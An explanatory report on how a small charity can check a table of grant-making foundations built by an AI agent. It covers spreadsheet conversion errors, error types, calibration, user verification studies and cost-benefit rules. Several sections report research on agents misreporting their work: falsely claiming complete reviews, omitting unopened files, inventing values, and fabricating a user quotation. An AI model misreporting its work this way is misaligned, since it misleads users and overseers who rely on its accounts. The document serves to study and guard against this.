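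Joining files can also introduce mistakes. Suppose the agent matches a file of names and addresses to a file of grant totals by foundation name. If 30 foundations have slightly different names in the two files, such as "The Smith Trust" and "Smith Trust", a join that keeps only exact matches drops them. If another 30 appear twice in the grants file, once for each of two financial years, each of them gets two rows. The table still has the 1,200 rows the charity expects, although 30 foundations are missing and 30 are listed twice.

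### Damage by the spreadsheet program

A table can be right when the agent finishes it and wrong after the user opens it. Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* lists changes that Excel makes by default when someone opens a text file, pastes data or types it in:

- It strips leading zeros, so 00123 becomes 123.
- It keeps only the first 15 digits of a long number and replaces the rest with zeros.
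- It reads a code such as 123E5 as a number in scientific notation, here 12,300,000.
- It turns date-like codes such as JAN1 into dates.

A British phone number in the contact column would lose its first zero. Users can switch these conversions off, or format the cells as text before pasting.

Genes once had names like SEPT1 and MARCH1, which Excel converts to dates, so geneticists have measured how common such damage is. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* screened 18 journals and found converted names in 704 of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files (19.6%). Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise in *Gene name errors* on a wider set of articles from 2014 to 2020. After opening every suspect file to rule out false alarms, they found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 articles (30.9%). The share was higher partly because their software also recognised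 five-digit numbers, which appear when Excel shows a date as a count of days since 1900.

These figures are shares of articles with at least one error, so the share of damaged cells was probably far smaller. But authors, reviewers and editors missed the errors, and the rate didn't fall after the earlier screen drew attention to the problem. Google Sheets converted the names as Excel did, but LibreOffice and Gnumeric did not.

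Geneticists eventually changed the names. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 in 2020, three years before Microsoft added the option to turn off date conversion, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft fixes Excel feature that forced scientists to rename human genes* (2023). The new names did not end the errors right away. *Gene Updater*, which presents a repair tool, still found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names published in June 2022.

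The charity's deadlines can be misread in a similar way. In Britain, 03/04/2027 means 3 April, but a spreadsheet program with American settings reads it as 4 March. This turns 132 of the 365 dates in an ordinary year into a different valid date. Dates with a day above 12 can't be swapped and usually stay as text, so a column that mixes text and dates is a warning sign.

### Why the table looks right

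Invented values look plausible because the model was trained on many real ones. A made-up deadline is a valid date in the coming months, and a made-up grant total is a believable sum for a small foundation. Checking for the right data type or a sensible range won't catch either.

Wrong cells are also surrounded by right ones. Even at an error rate of 10%, someone who checks a few cells will mostly find them correct and may conclude that the rest are too. A person who fills in a table by hand often marks doubtful entries with a question mark or a note to call the foundation. An agent may give a guess the same font and number format as a figure from an audited report, unless the user asks it to mark guesses.

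Early mistakes can be the hardest to see because the later steps are consistent with them. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that a misinterpretation at the start carries through the rest of the work. If the agent takes "local" to mean the county when the charity meant the town, it will search, filter and count by county, and every total will agree with the rows. Wang and colleagues found wrong calculations in 37.5% of the agents' data-analysis work and think false assumptions about the instructions were the likely cause. In one kind of error, an agent grouped entries by date without being asked, and the arithmetic in such a table can still be entirely correct.

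### Random and systematic errors

Random errors affect single cells without a pattern, as when an agent misreads one digit. Systematic errors have a cause that affects every row with the same source, rule or format. The gene names are an example, since the same names go wrong each time. When Abeysooriya and colleagues turned the five-digit numbers in a sample of damaged files back into dates, 86% fell in March or September. Web sources can also cause systematic errors. In *Attribute or Abstain*, five of the failed claims cited the same page, which no longer existed when the researchers looked it up.

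Suppose a regional directory lists grants in thousands of pounds and the agent enters the numbers as pounds for 40 foundations. A checker who finds one of these errors and corrects only that cell leaves 39 others in the table. It is better to find the cause and check every row that came from the directory. A random error doesn't show which other rows are wrong, so the charity needs a random sample to estimate how many more errors there are.

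| Cause | Cells it affects | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| "Last year" taken to mean the wrong period | One whole column | The agent's definition, compared with a few reports |
| Another trust of the same name | Most of one row | The charity number and address in the official register |
| Misread units or headings in a PDF | Every value from that document | At least one value from each document |
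| A skipped line during retyping | All cells below it in the column | The last rows of the table |
| A faulty join | Foundations with varying or repeated names | Names missing or repeated after the join |
| Automatic conversion | All values of a certain form | Codes with leading zeros, long numbers and dates |
| A misread digit | Single cells anywhere | A random sample |

Running the agent again helps with random errors, because a second run is unlikely to misread the same digit in the same way. Runs can differ a lot; in *Attribute or Abstain*, two runs of the agent pipeline shared only about a third of the companies they found. But a second run may well use the same interpretation of "last year", and Excel will strip the same zeros every time. Where two runs agree, the charity can worry less about errors in single cells, but it still has to check the definitions, sources and conversions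 that both runs share.

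## Can the agent's own report of its work be trusted?

An agent usually delivers a table with a short message about how it did the work. If the agent reports that it checked all 1,200 foundations against their own websites, the charity may decide that it has little left to check. In 2026, researchers compared such messages with logs of what the agents had done. Many messages described work that, according to the logs, the agent had not done, which is known as overclaiming. Others did not mention large gaps in the work.

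### Claims of a complete review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) presents the benchmark OverclaimBench. In each of its five tasks, an agent has to review a folder of files and write a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
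|---|---|---|
| Plan a software team's next work period from its backlog | 519 | 3 |
| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the set-up of a company's cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 |

The tasks were long but feasible. Each of the eight commercial models tested could fit all the files for any one task into its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so those models didn't skip files for lack of room. The commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

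A program used the logs to determine which files each agent had opened. It applied a lenient test, counting a file as opened if any tool's output contained a single line unique to that file. An AI judge then compared the list of unopened files with the agent's final message and report, and recorded whether the agent had disclosed that it skipped files, left this out, or claimed to have read everything. The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of these runs.

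| Model | Opened every file | Disclosed the gap | Passed over the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they misled the user, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the unopened files, so users were misled in more than half of all runs. The instructions had asked the agents to report how they scoped their review, so asking for an account of the work isn't enough to get an accurate one.

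Some of the claims were far from true. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. Omissions can be harder to spot than false claims. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. By contrast, in one run Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and named the largest group it hadn't read.

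Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. These figures pool all five tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Agents that told users their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the defects were hard to find.

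Many general agents, including Cowork, split a large job among sub-agents. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect in another 1,200 runs with six models, requiring sub-agents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest. With sub-agents, the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. When a review was incomplete, however, the agent misled the user more often with sub-agents (93.8% of cases, up from 80.7%). The overall share of misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31%, because many more reviews were complete.

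OverclaimBench doesn't test table building, and its agents got a fixed folder of files, whereas the charity's agent has to find its sources. A one-page brief may not show that the agent skipped a file, but a table still has a row of eight cells for a foundation whose website the agent never opened. The agent has to leave those cells empty, which may make the gap easier to see than in a brief, or fill them from somewhere else, possibly with invented values.

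The researchers also made the tasks demanding on purpose, since simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the percentages don't predict how often it would occur in everyday requests. But a job with 1,200 organisations is long and repetitive, and in that respect it is closer to these tasks than to a list of 15 receipts. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may bias comparisons between companies.

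### Reports on everyday work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, randomly sampled real sessions between software developers and coding agents from a public collection. They compared 435 of the agents' work reports with the session logs up to each report. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it supported, and 100 of those reports had more than one such claim.

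The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The rest misreported a number, an action or the result of a check, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. This set includes only errors that users noticed, so the mix may be different for errors that nobody caught.

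Most of these agents had done real work, which made their false claims more believable. One agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14, although the folder listing showed ten. Another ran a program that checks code for errors, kept only the line of output with the number of files checked (236), and reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found an error. Similarly, an agent might tell the charity that it has validated all the deadlines when a script has only confirmed that every cell in the column contains a date.

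The study covers software work by developers who chose to share their logs, so the 37% figure may not hold for spreadsheets. Sorting out a challenged claim took another 4.3 user messages on average and a median of about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, and it found about 60% of them. A version guided by the researchers' list of error types found 87%.

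### What the makers measure and what they ask for

Anthropic measures what it calls false completion claims, in which a model presents a task as complete, successful or verified when it isn't. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports fewer such claims than for earlier models. The result comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one AI model probes another and a judge model scores the behaviour. Anthropic warns that such scores are useful mainly for comparing models, so a user can't infer from them how often to expect a false claim.

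Anthropic also screens training sessions for final reports that contradict what the model did. On a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.59% of sessions for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. For Fable 5, it flagged about 0.20% of all training sessions. These rates are far lower than those in OverclaimBench, where Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of runs.

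Both figures can be right. Anthropic's screening flags only clear-cut cases, and its training tasks cover much more than long file reviews. The benchmark also counts it as a false report when an agent opened 219 of 221 files and claimed to have opened them all. For the charity, false reports are probably rare on short, well-defined jobs and may be common on long ones.

In another test, a model summarises a failed coding session. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog post about an earlier Anthropic system card, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases and Fable 5 in 4.6%. Fable 5 may have done so much worse on OverclaimBench because an agent there has to keep track of what it hasn't opened, whereas the coding session itself contains the failing tests and unfinished features.

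Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best overall score to date on the company's simulated sessions, which now include longer tasks and impossible ones. That score combines many kinds of behaviour, such as helping with misuse and overstepping limits, so it doesn't measure how much false completion claims have fallen.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. They also describe how OpenAI had earlier traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. To fix this, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it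 to admit that it left a possible but tedious task unfinished. The only Google model the researchers tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has since been superseded. It left files unopened in all 40 runs and disclosed this in six.

These results fall well short of what the companies ask of their models. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave and is used in training them, asks a model to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made. It also allows the model to simply report that it sees no way to do a task as specified. The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, treats leaving out details to create a false impression as misleading, just like making an untrue statement. It also ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

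Opus 5 came closest to this standard in OverclaimBench, but it disclosed the gap in only 41% of its incomplete reviews. The comparison isn't exact, because the Model Spec's rule concerns deliberate deception, while Smyth and colleagues don't judge intent. An agent that lost track of which files it had opened could fail their test without meaning to deceive, but its report would still mislead a user who relied on it.

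### Confidence as a guide to review

An agent can also rate its confidence in each cell, so that a person can check the doubtful ones first. This works best if the ratings are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the agent is right. For example, about 90% of the cells it rates at 90% should be correct.

Suppose the charity's agent rates all 9,600 cells and 960 of them are wrong, which is the 10% error rate considered earlier. The table shows two ways the errors could be spread across the ratings.

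| Stated confidence | Cells | Wrong cells, calibrated agent | Wrong cells, overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6,000 | 60 | 480 |
| 90% | 2,400 | 240 | 288 |
| 45% | 1,200 | 660 | 192 |
| Total | 9,600 | 960 | 960 |

At 20 seconds a cell, the charity can check the 1,200 lowest-rated cells in just under seven hours. The share of all errors in the cells it checks is

share of errors = share of cells checked × error rate among them / overall error rate

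For the calibrated agent, this share is 0.125 × 0.55 / 0.10, or about 69%. If the reviewer finds and corrects all of these errors, 300 errors remain, and the error rate falls from 10% to about 3%. For the overconfident agent, the share is 0.125 × 0.16 / 0.10, or 20%, and the error rate falls only to 8%. Checking 1,200 random cells would cover about 12.5% of the errors, so the overconfident agent's ratings are only slightly better than chance.

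An agent's confidence ratings can help a reviewer choose which cells to check if wrong cells get lower ratings than right ones, even if the percentages themselves are off. An agent that rates every cell at 90% in a table where 90% are right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the reviewer decide which ones to check.

Ratings are least useful for errors the agent has no reason to suspect. If it takes "last year" to mean the wrong period, it may rate all 1,200 totals at 99%, because each one matches a real report. Smyth and colleagues saw a similar problem when they gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then certified that it had checked the argument line by line.

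Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that measures whether models decline to answer when they don't know. The models answer factual questions from memory. The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining, out of those it could not answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Small differences between the rates mean little because the models ran at different effort settings, but the differences here are large.

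The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the agent failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose the agent cannot find the deadlines of 100 foundations and has no correct date in memory. If it behaved as in this test, a rate of 59% would mean 59 invented dates and 41 blanks, while a rate of 4% would mean four invented dates. An agent with web search relies less on memory, but *AlphaEval* found that some agents fall back on memory when a search fails.

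On the public part of the same test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 answered more questions than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, which adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, was about the same. Under that scoring, guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

The charity may need a stricter rule. If a wrong value does *c* times as much harm as a right value does good, and an empty cell counts as zero, then entering a value is worthwhile only when the probability that it is right exceeds

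*c* / (1 + *c*)

If listing a wrong deadline does nine times as much harm as listing a right one does good, the charity can tell the agent to leave out any deadline it is less than 90% sure of. This rule is only as reliable as the agent's estimates of its own certainty.

That sense can vary by subject. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November 2026 system card, quotes the card's description of Mythos 5.2 as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after tests with scientists. A good record on one kind of question therefore doesn't guarantee useful ratings on another, and no agent in these tests was asked to rate the cells of a table.

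The charity can test whether the agent is calibrated on its own table by checking 100 random cells from the group rated at 99%. In the example above, it should find about one error if the agent is calibrated and about eight if it is overconfident. The charity has to spend some of its checking time on highly rated cells anyway, because nothing else in this method would uncover errors the agent was confident about.

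### What to ask the agent for

A general assurance that the work is complete gives the charity nothing to check. It is more useful to ask the agent to list the sources it opened and the assumptions it made, and to enter a fixed value wherever it could not find a fact.

The list should give the addresses the agent opened for each foundation, so that the charity can compare them with the agent's log if the product provides one. If the list has 1,200 websites and the log has 700, the values in the other 500 rows came from somewhere else, perhaps a directory. They may still be right, but the charity can check those rows first.

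The log has to come from software, because an agent can also make up a record. Anthropic's system card describes how Fable 5.1 needed a user's approval before deleting something and supplied a quotation the user had never written. If the product has no readable log, the charity can have the agent fetch pages with a program that saves each page with its address and the time. The charity should then open a few of the saved files to check that they are real pages.

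When sub-agents do some of the work, their logs matter too, and some programs store them separately from the main agent's log. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 can pass on claims from sub-agents without verifying them.

Even a complete log shows only that the agent opened a page. In OverclaimBench, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines. Agents also failed to report a defect about 17% of the time when all the evidence for it appeared in their tool results. Checking whether a figure in the table comes from the page cited for it requires a separate test.

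An empty cell could mean the foundation publishes no deadline, its website didn't load, or the agent never looked. The charity can tell the agent to enter NOT FOUND when it read the relevant pages without finding the fact, and NOT OPENED when it could not read them. A blank then means the agent skipped the cell. In number columns, the agent should never enter 0 for a missing amount, because a zero looks like a real value and lowers the average.

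The log can show that the agent searched before it wrote NOT FOUND, and which pages it opened, but not whether the fact is published somewhere else. Someone can look up a few of these cells by hand to see whether the agent gave up too early. If the charity knows that many small trusts publish no deadline, it also has reason to suspect a column with 1,200 plausible dates and no NOT FOUND.

An agent can also overuse the value to avoid making mistakes. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for making no false claims would encourage them to leave out real results. The charity should therefore check how many values the agent found as well as how many are right.

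The list of assumptions should state how the agent interpreted terms such as "last year", "local" and "given", and which source it used when two conflicted. The log is least helpful for checking these assumptions. It can show that the agent opened the 2025 reports, and a formula can show which rows the agent added up, but neither shows whether the charity meant that year or those rows.

The list will also leave out any assumption the agent didn't notice making, and tests by Wen and colleagues suggest there may be many of these. The charity can reduce this risk by naming the terms it wants defined and asking for the definitions before the agent starts.

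## What do people and small organisations check in practice?

Researchers have recorded how people check chatbot answers and supervise coding agents, and have surveyed people who use AI for data work. None of these studies followed a small organisation as it checked a table built by an agent. The closest evidence comes from journalists, volunteers and data projects that described their own methods, and people who publish their methods probably check more than most.

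### Accepting the result

Some people check nothing. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. 82 people consulted a source other than AI on all six questions, and 63 did so on none.

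Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. People searched somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they did not search more when its answer was wrong. The participants knew about the extension and had a search button in front of them, so people may well check less in ordinary work. But only 10 pence a question was at stake, and people may check more when the stakes are higher.

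People appear more careful when they describe their own checking in surveys. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt*. Among those who had trouble with unreliable output, 91.5% said they verify AI output, compared with 80.8% of the others. These figures don't show how often people check, since someone who checks one answer in fifty could truthfully say they verify.

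A program that requires people to approve each stage of the work can't make them look closely. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly software engineering students and researchers, try CoSLR, an AI system for literature reviews that has such approval steps. After about 15 minutes, 22 rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 19 rated it at 1 or 2. These ratings show what people say they would accept after a short trial, and the participants might be more careful with a review that carried their name.

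People may also question a file less when it looks finished. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) used AI classifiers to look for 11 kinds of user behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more instructions in these conversations than in the others but questioned the result less.

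| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Specified a format | +14.5 percentage points |
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Noticed missing context | −5.2 points |
| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 points |

The drops are small, and they are only correlations. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking, but also that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page. The classifiers also analysed only the chat, so the data would not show whether someone opened a spreadsheet and compared it with the source documents, as a careful user would. Anthropic sensibly advises users to ask whether a polished result is accurate and complete, but the study did not test whether doing so reduces errors.

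### Supervising the agent while it works

A user can watch the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong, instead of checking the finished result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

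Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when they see a problem. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But the users who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the rest from the start, and an AI model classified the reasons for interruptions.

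It is also unclear how much of this applies to work with tables. A programmer may notice an error message while the agent is running, but someone watching an agent open hundreds of foundation websites is unlikely to notice that one grant total came from the wrong year. Step-by-step supervision also becomes harder as jobs get longer. Anthropic estimates that when other companies' software used Claude, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

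### Looking at the output

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked researchers, nearly all in the United States, to describe one recent programming task they had done with AI and how they judged the result. Their paper, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analyses 506 accounts from the summer of 2025. The most common kind of task was data handling, such as merging, cleaning or reformatting tables.

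| How the researcher judged the result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain its output | 2.8% |
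| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Compared with a second AI | 0.4% |

Running code shows only that it doesn't crash, and a script that drops 30 foundations from a table can still run without errors. Researchers who handled data often went further, and only 26 of the 121 mentioned only running the code. One first tried the code on two small files they had made with obvious right answers. Others wrote that they had been "eyeballing the result", without saying what they looked for. One admitted reading less of the code as a project became longer and more complicated.

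The researchers also rated their confidence in their ability to evaluate the output. This confidence was unrelated to the number of checks they described, but it was higher among those who trusted the tool or their own skills. A volunteer who tells the charity that the table is fine may therefore have checked very little. The charity would do better to ask which rows the volunteer compared with which sources.

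None of these studies counted how many people look only at the first rows of a table, which is tempting because those rows are on the screen when the file opens. The first rows are a poor sample because an agent probably finds the best-known foundations first, and if it skips a line while retyping a column, only the rows below that line are wrong.

Looking for surprising values works better when the person knows the subject. In *Parsing PDFs with Antigravity*, Waite (2025) describes using Google's coding agent on the salary list of the University of Nebraska, where he teaches. The list is a 1,957-page PDF in which people with several sources of pay take up several lines. He asked the agent only to try a picture of the first page, but within about ten minutes it had written a script and converted the whole document.

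The agent tested its script on random samples of the data as it worked, but it assumed that lines without a budget code at the start were mistakes and removed them. Those lines contained the additional salaries of people such as professors with endowed chairs. Waite found the problem through his own spot checks and traced it to five lines of the script. He explained how the salaries were laid out, and about eight minutes later he had a much better table, though some names still had stray spaces.

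The agent's own tests did not help, presumably because they relied on the same assumption as the script. Waite knew that some of his colleagues had more than one line, but someone without that knowledge would have seen a tidy table of plausible salaries. The charity is in a similar position with foundations it has never dealt with, so its spot checks should include a few foundations that its staff know well.

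Few people seem to rerun a job to see whether the result changes. None of the accounts from newsrooms and data projects describes doing so, and only two of the 506 researchers compared one AI's output with another's.

### Comparing with a known answer

OpenElections, a volunteer project, converts official election results into spreadsheets. Willison (2025) quotes its account of using AI on results from Texas. In six weeks the project converted results for more than half of the state's 254 counties. One file had to be processed in 100-page chunks and took an hour, but the finished table matched the official vote totals. Comparing a table with a total known from another source, called a control total, takes far less time than rereading every precinct's results.

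When no such total exists, an organisation can try the AI on work that people have already done. For its yearly report on religious restrictions, Pew Research Center has five trained coders spend about four months answering more than 30 questions about each of 198 countries and territories. *Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?* (2026) describes how Pew gave Google's NotebookLM the documents for 2021 and compared the results with the coders' answers. A small charity that once compiled a list of 50 funders by hand can likewise have the agent rebuild that list before it starts on the 1,200, as long as the agent can't see the old list and the charity allows for facts that have changed.

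A third way is to create the known answers by checking a sample by hand. *Using LLMs in Data Journalism Can Be Trustworthy* (2026), published by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, describes an analysis of 65,918 posts from Elon Musk's X account. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified posts by whether they were about race and related topics, and a manual check of 400 posts found that it was 93% accurate. If that rate holds for the rest, the model misclassified about 4,600 posts.

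Accuracy can be misleading when the category of interest is rare. If only 7% of the posts had been about race, a model that found none of them would also have scored 93%. The article advises journalists to classify a random sample by hand, ideally a few hundred rows, and to change the instructions or the model until the accuracy is good enough. Anyone who does this should measure the final accuracy on fresh rows, because the revised instructions may fit the first sample better than the rest of the data.

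### Checking what matters most

Many newsrooms concentrate their checks on what they will publish. The news company Semafor (2026) used AI to extract 4,900 claims from conference transcripts, each tied to a specific quotation. Its journalists then reviewed every theme the software had drawn from the claims, along with the supporting quotations, and kept the best-supported themes. The New York Times, which has far more staff, has a similar rule. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the newspaper's journalists treat AI output as leads and check every quote or finding against the primary evidence before publication.

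This approach protects readers from false statements, but it doesn't reveal what the AI missed. Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records* describes a project in which people review every case that the software flags as misconduct. This review removes false alarms but doesn't find misconduct in cases the software didn't flag. The team therefore also tests the software on cases that people have prepared by hand, from every year and every type of agency in the collection.

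Online Journalism Blog's *Managing a mass FOI project?* (2026) recommends AI for work that the audience won't see, such as an overview of which public bodies answered which questions. This is one journalist's advice. Its weakness is that if the overview wrongly shows that few hospitals answered a question, the reporter may drop that question and never notice the mistake. Similarly, the charity might never look at a suitable foundation if the table gives the wrong area for it.

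### Approving every record

Some organisations check everything. OpenSanctions, which maintains a database of sanctioned people and companies, reports in *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* that a model invented a birth date, a birthplace and a family relationship. A person now compares each AI extraction side by side with its source before it enters the database. The number of corrections ranges from a handful to hundreds per dataset.

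Checking AI's work can cancel out much of the benefit of using it. In the early days of ChatGPT, a reporter described using AI to extract about 2,500 records from a PDF, in an account on the website of GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Any row could be wrong, so the reporter had to check every field and doubted that AI had saved much work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so fewer fields would need correcting today, but checking every field still takes time.

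When records arrive a few at a time, holding them temporarily makes them easier to approve. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a cleaning service whose employees upload forms for completed jobs. An AI agent decides whether each form updates an existing record or needs a new one, and a wrong decision could overwrite a good record and affect payouts. CJ Combs, a consultant who worked on the system, added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary store and checks for duplicates and signs of overwriting. An employee receives a notice and can undo a mistake. Combs gives no figure for how many mistakes this has caught, and the employee may miss those that the second agent doesn't flag.

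A process that worked once can also fail when its sources change. Local News Matters' *A playbook for newsrooms revolutionizing election coverage with AI, part II* (2026) describes how a nonprofit newsroom collected live election results from county websites. Changes to the page layout or the order of candidates broke its tools, and staff had to monitor and correct the results throughout election night. Some counties published no template beforehand, so the newsroom couldn't fully test its tools. The charity should expect similar problems when it updates its table next year, because some foundations will have redesigned their websites.

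### When is a check worth its cost?

Skipping a check can be reasonable. A check pays for itself if

error probability × detection rate × cost of the error > cost of the check

The detection rate is the share of errors that the check finds. The left side is the loss that the check is expected to prevent.

Suppose the charity's staff time costs £15 an hour, 10% of the values are wrong, and a check finds 80% of the errors. Calling a wrong phone number and then looking up the right one wastes two minutes, or 50 pence. Checking a number takes 20 seconds, or about 8 pence.

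For deadlines, suppose the charity has chosen 60 foundations to apply to. The average grant is £5,000 and one application in ten succeeds, so a missed deadline costs £500 on average. If half of the wrong dates would make the charity miss the real deadline, a wrong date costs £250 on average. Finding the deadline on a website or in a PDF takes two minutes, which costs 50 pence.

| | Phone number | Deadline of a chosen foundation |
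|---|---|---|
| Error probability | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of an error | £0.50 | £250 |
| Expected loss prevented | £0.04 | £20 |
| Cost of the check | £0.08 | £0.50 |
| Worth checking if the error probability is above | 21% | 0.25% |

Checking all 1,200 phone numbers would cost about £100 and prevent about £48 in losses, so the charity can instead correct them as it uses them. Checking the 60 deadlines would cost £30 and prevent about £1,200 in losses. These figures are guesses, but the losses prevented by checking the deadlines are so much larger than the cost that even large mistakes in the assumptions wouldn't change the decision to check them.

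The rule treats every cell separately, so it undervalues the first few checks in a column. If the spreadsheet program has removed the leading zero from every phone number, looking at a few of them reveals all 1,200 errors. A few checks in each column are therefore worthwhile even when checking the whole column isn't. They also give the charity a first idea of the error probability, which it would otherwise have to guess.

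Any judgment of how serious an error is should include harm to other people. A wrong birth date in a sanctions database may do its makers little harm, but it could lead a bank to mistake an innocent customer for a sanctioned person.

### When the checker and the organisation want different things

In an organisation, the person who spends time checking often doesn't bear the full consequences of an error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this situation mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker either does a task by hand or delegates it to AI and decides how much effort *s*, from 0 to 1, to put into checking the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand.

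The worker gets the task right with probability *p<sub>w</sub>* and the AI with probability *p<sub>a</sub>*. The detection rate φ(*s*) rises with effort, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. One form the researchers use is

φ(*s*) = 1 − e<sup>−α*s*</sup>

where α is the worker's skill at checking. The probability that a delegated task ends up right is then

*p<sub>a</sub>* + (1 − *p<sub>a</sub>*) × φ(*s*) × *p<sub>w</sub>*

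The second term covers the cases in which the AI is wrong, the worker notices and the repair succeeds. If a right result brings the worker a benefit *b*, a wrong one brings a loss *ℓ*, doing the task by hand costs *C<sub>w</sub>* and checking costs *C<sub>v</sub>*(*s*), then the net value of checking to the worker is

(1 − *p<sub>a</sub>*) × φ(*s*) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) × *p<sub>w</sub>* − *C<sub>w</sub>*] − *C<sub>v</sub>*(*s*)

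This is the cost rule with two additions, because redoing the task takes time and the new result may be wrong as well.

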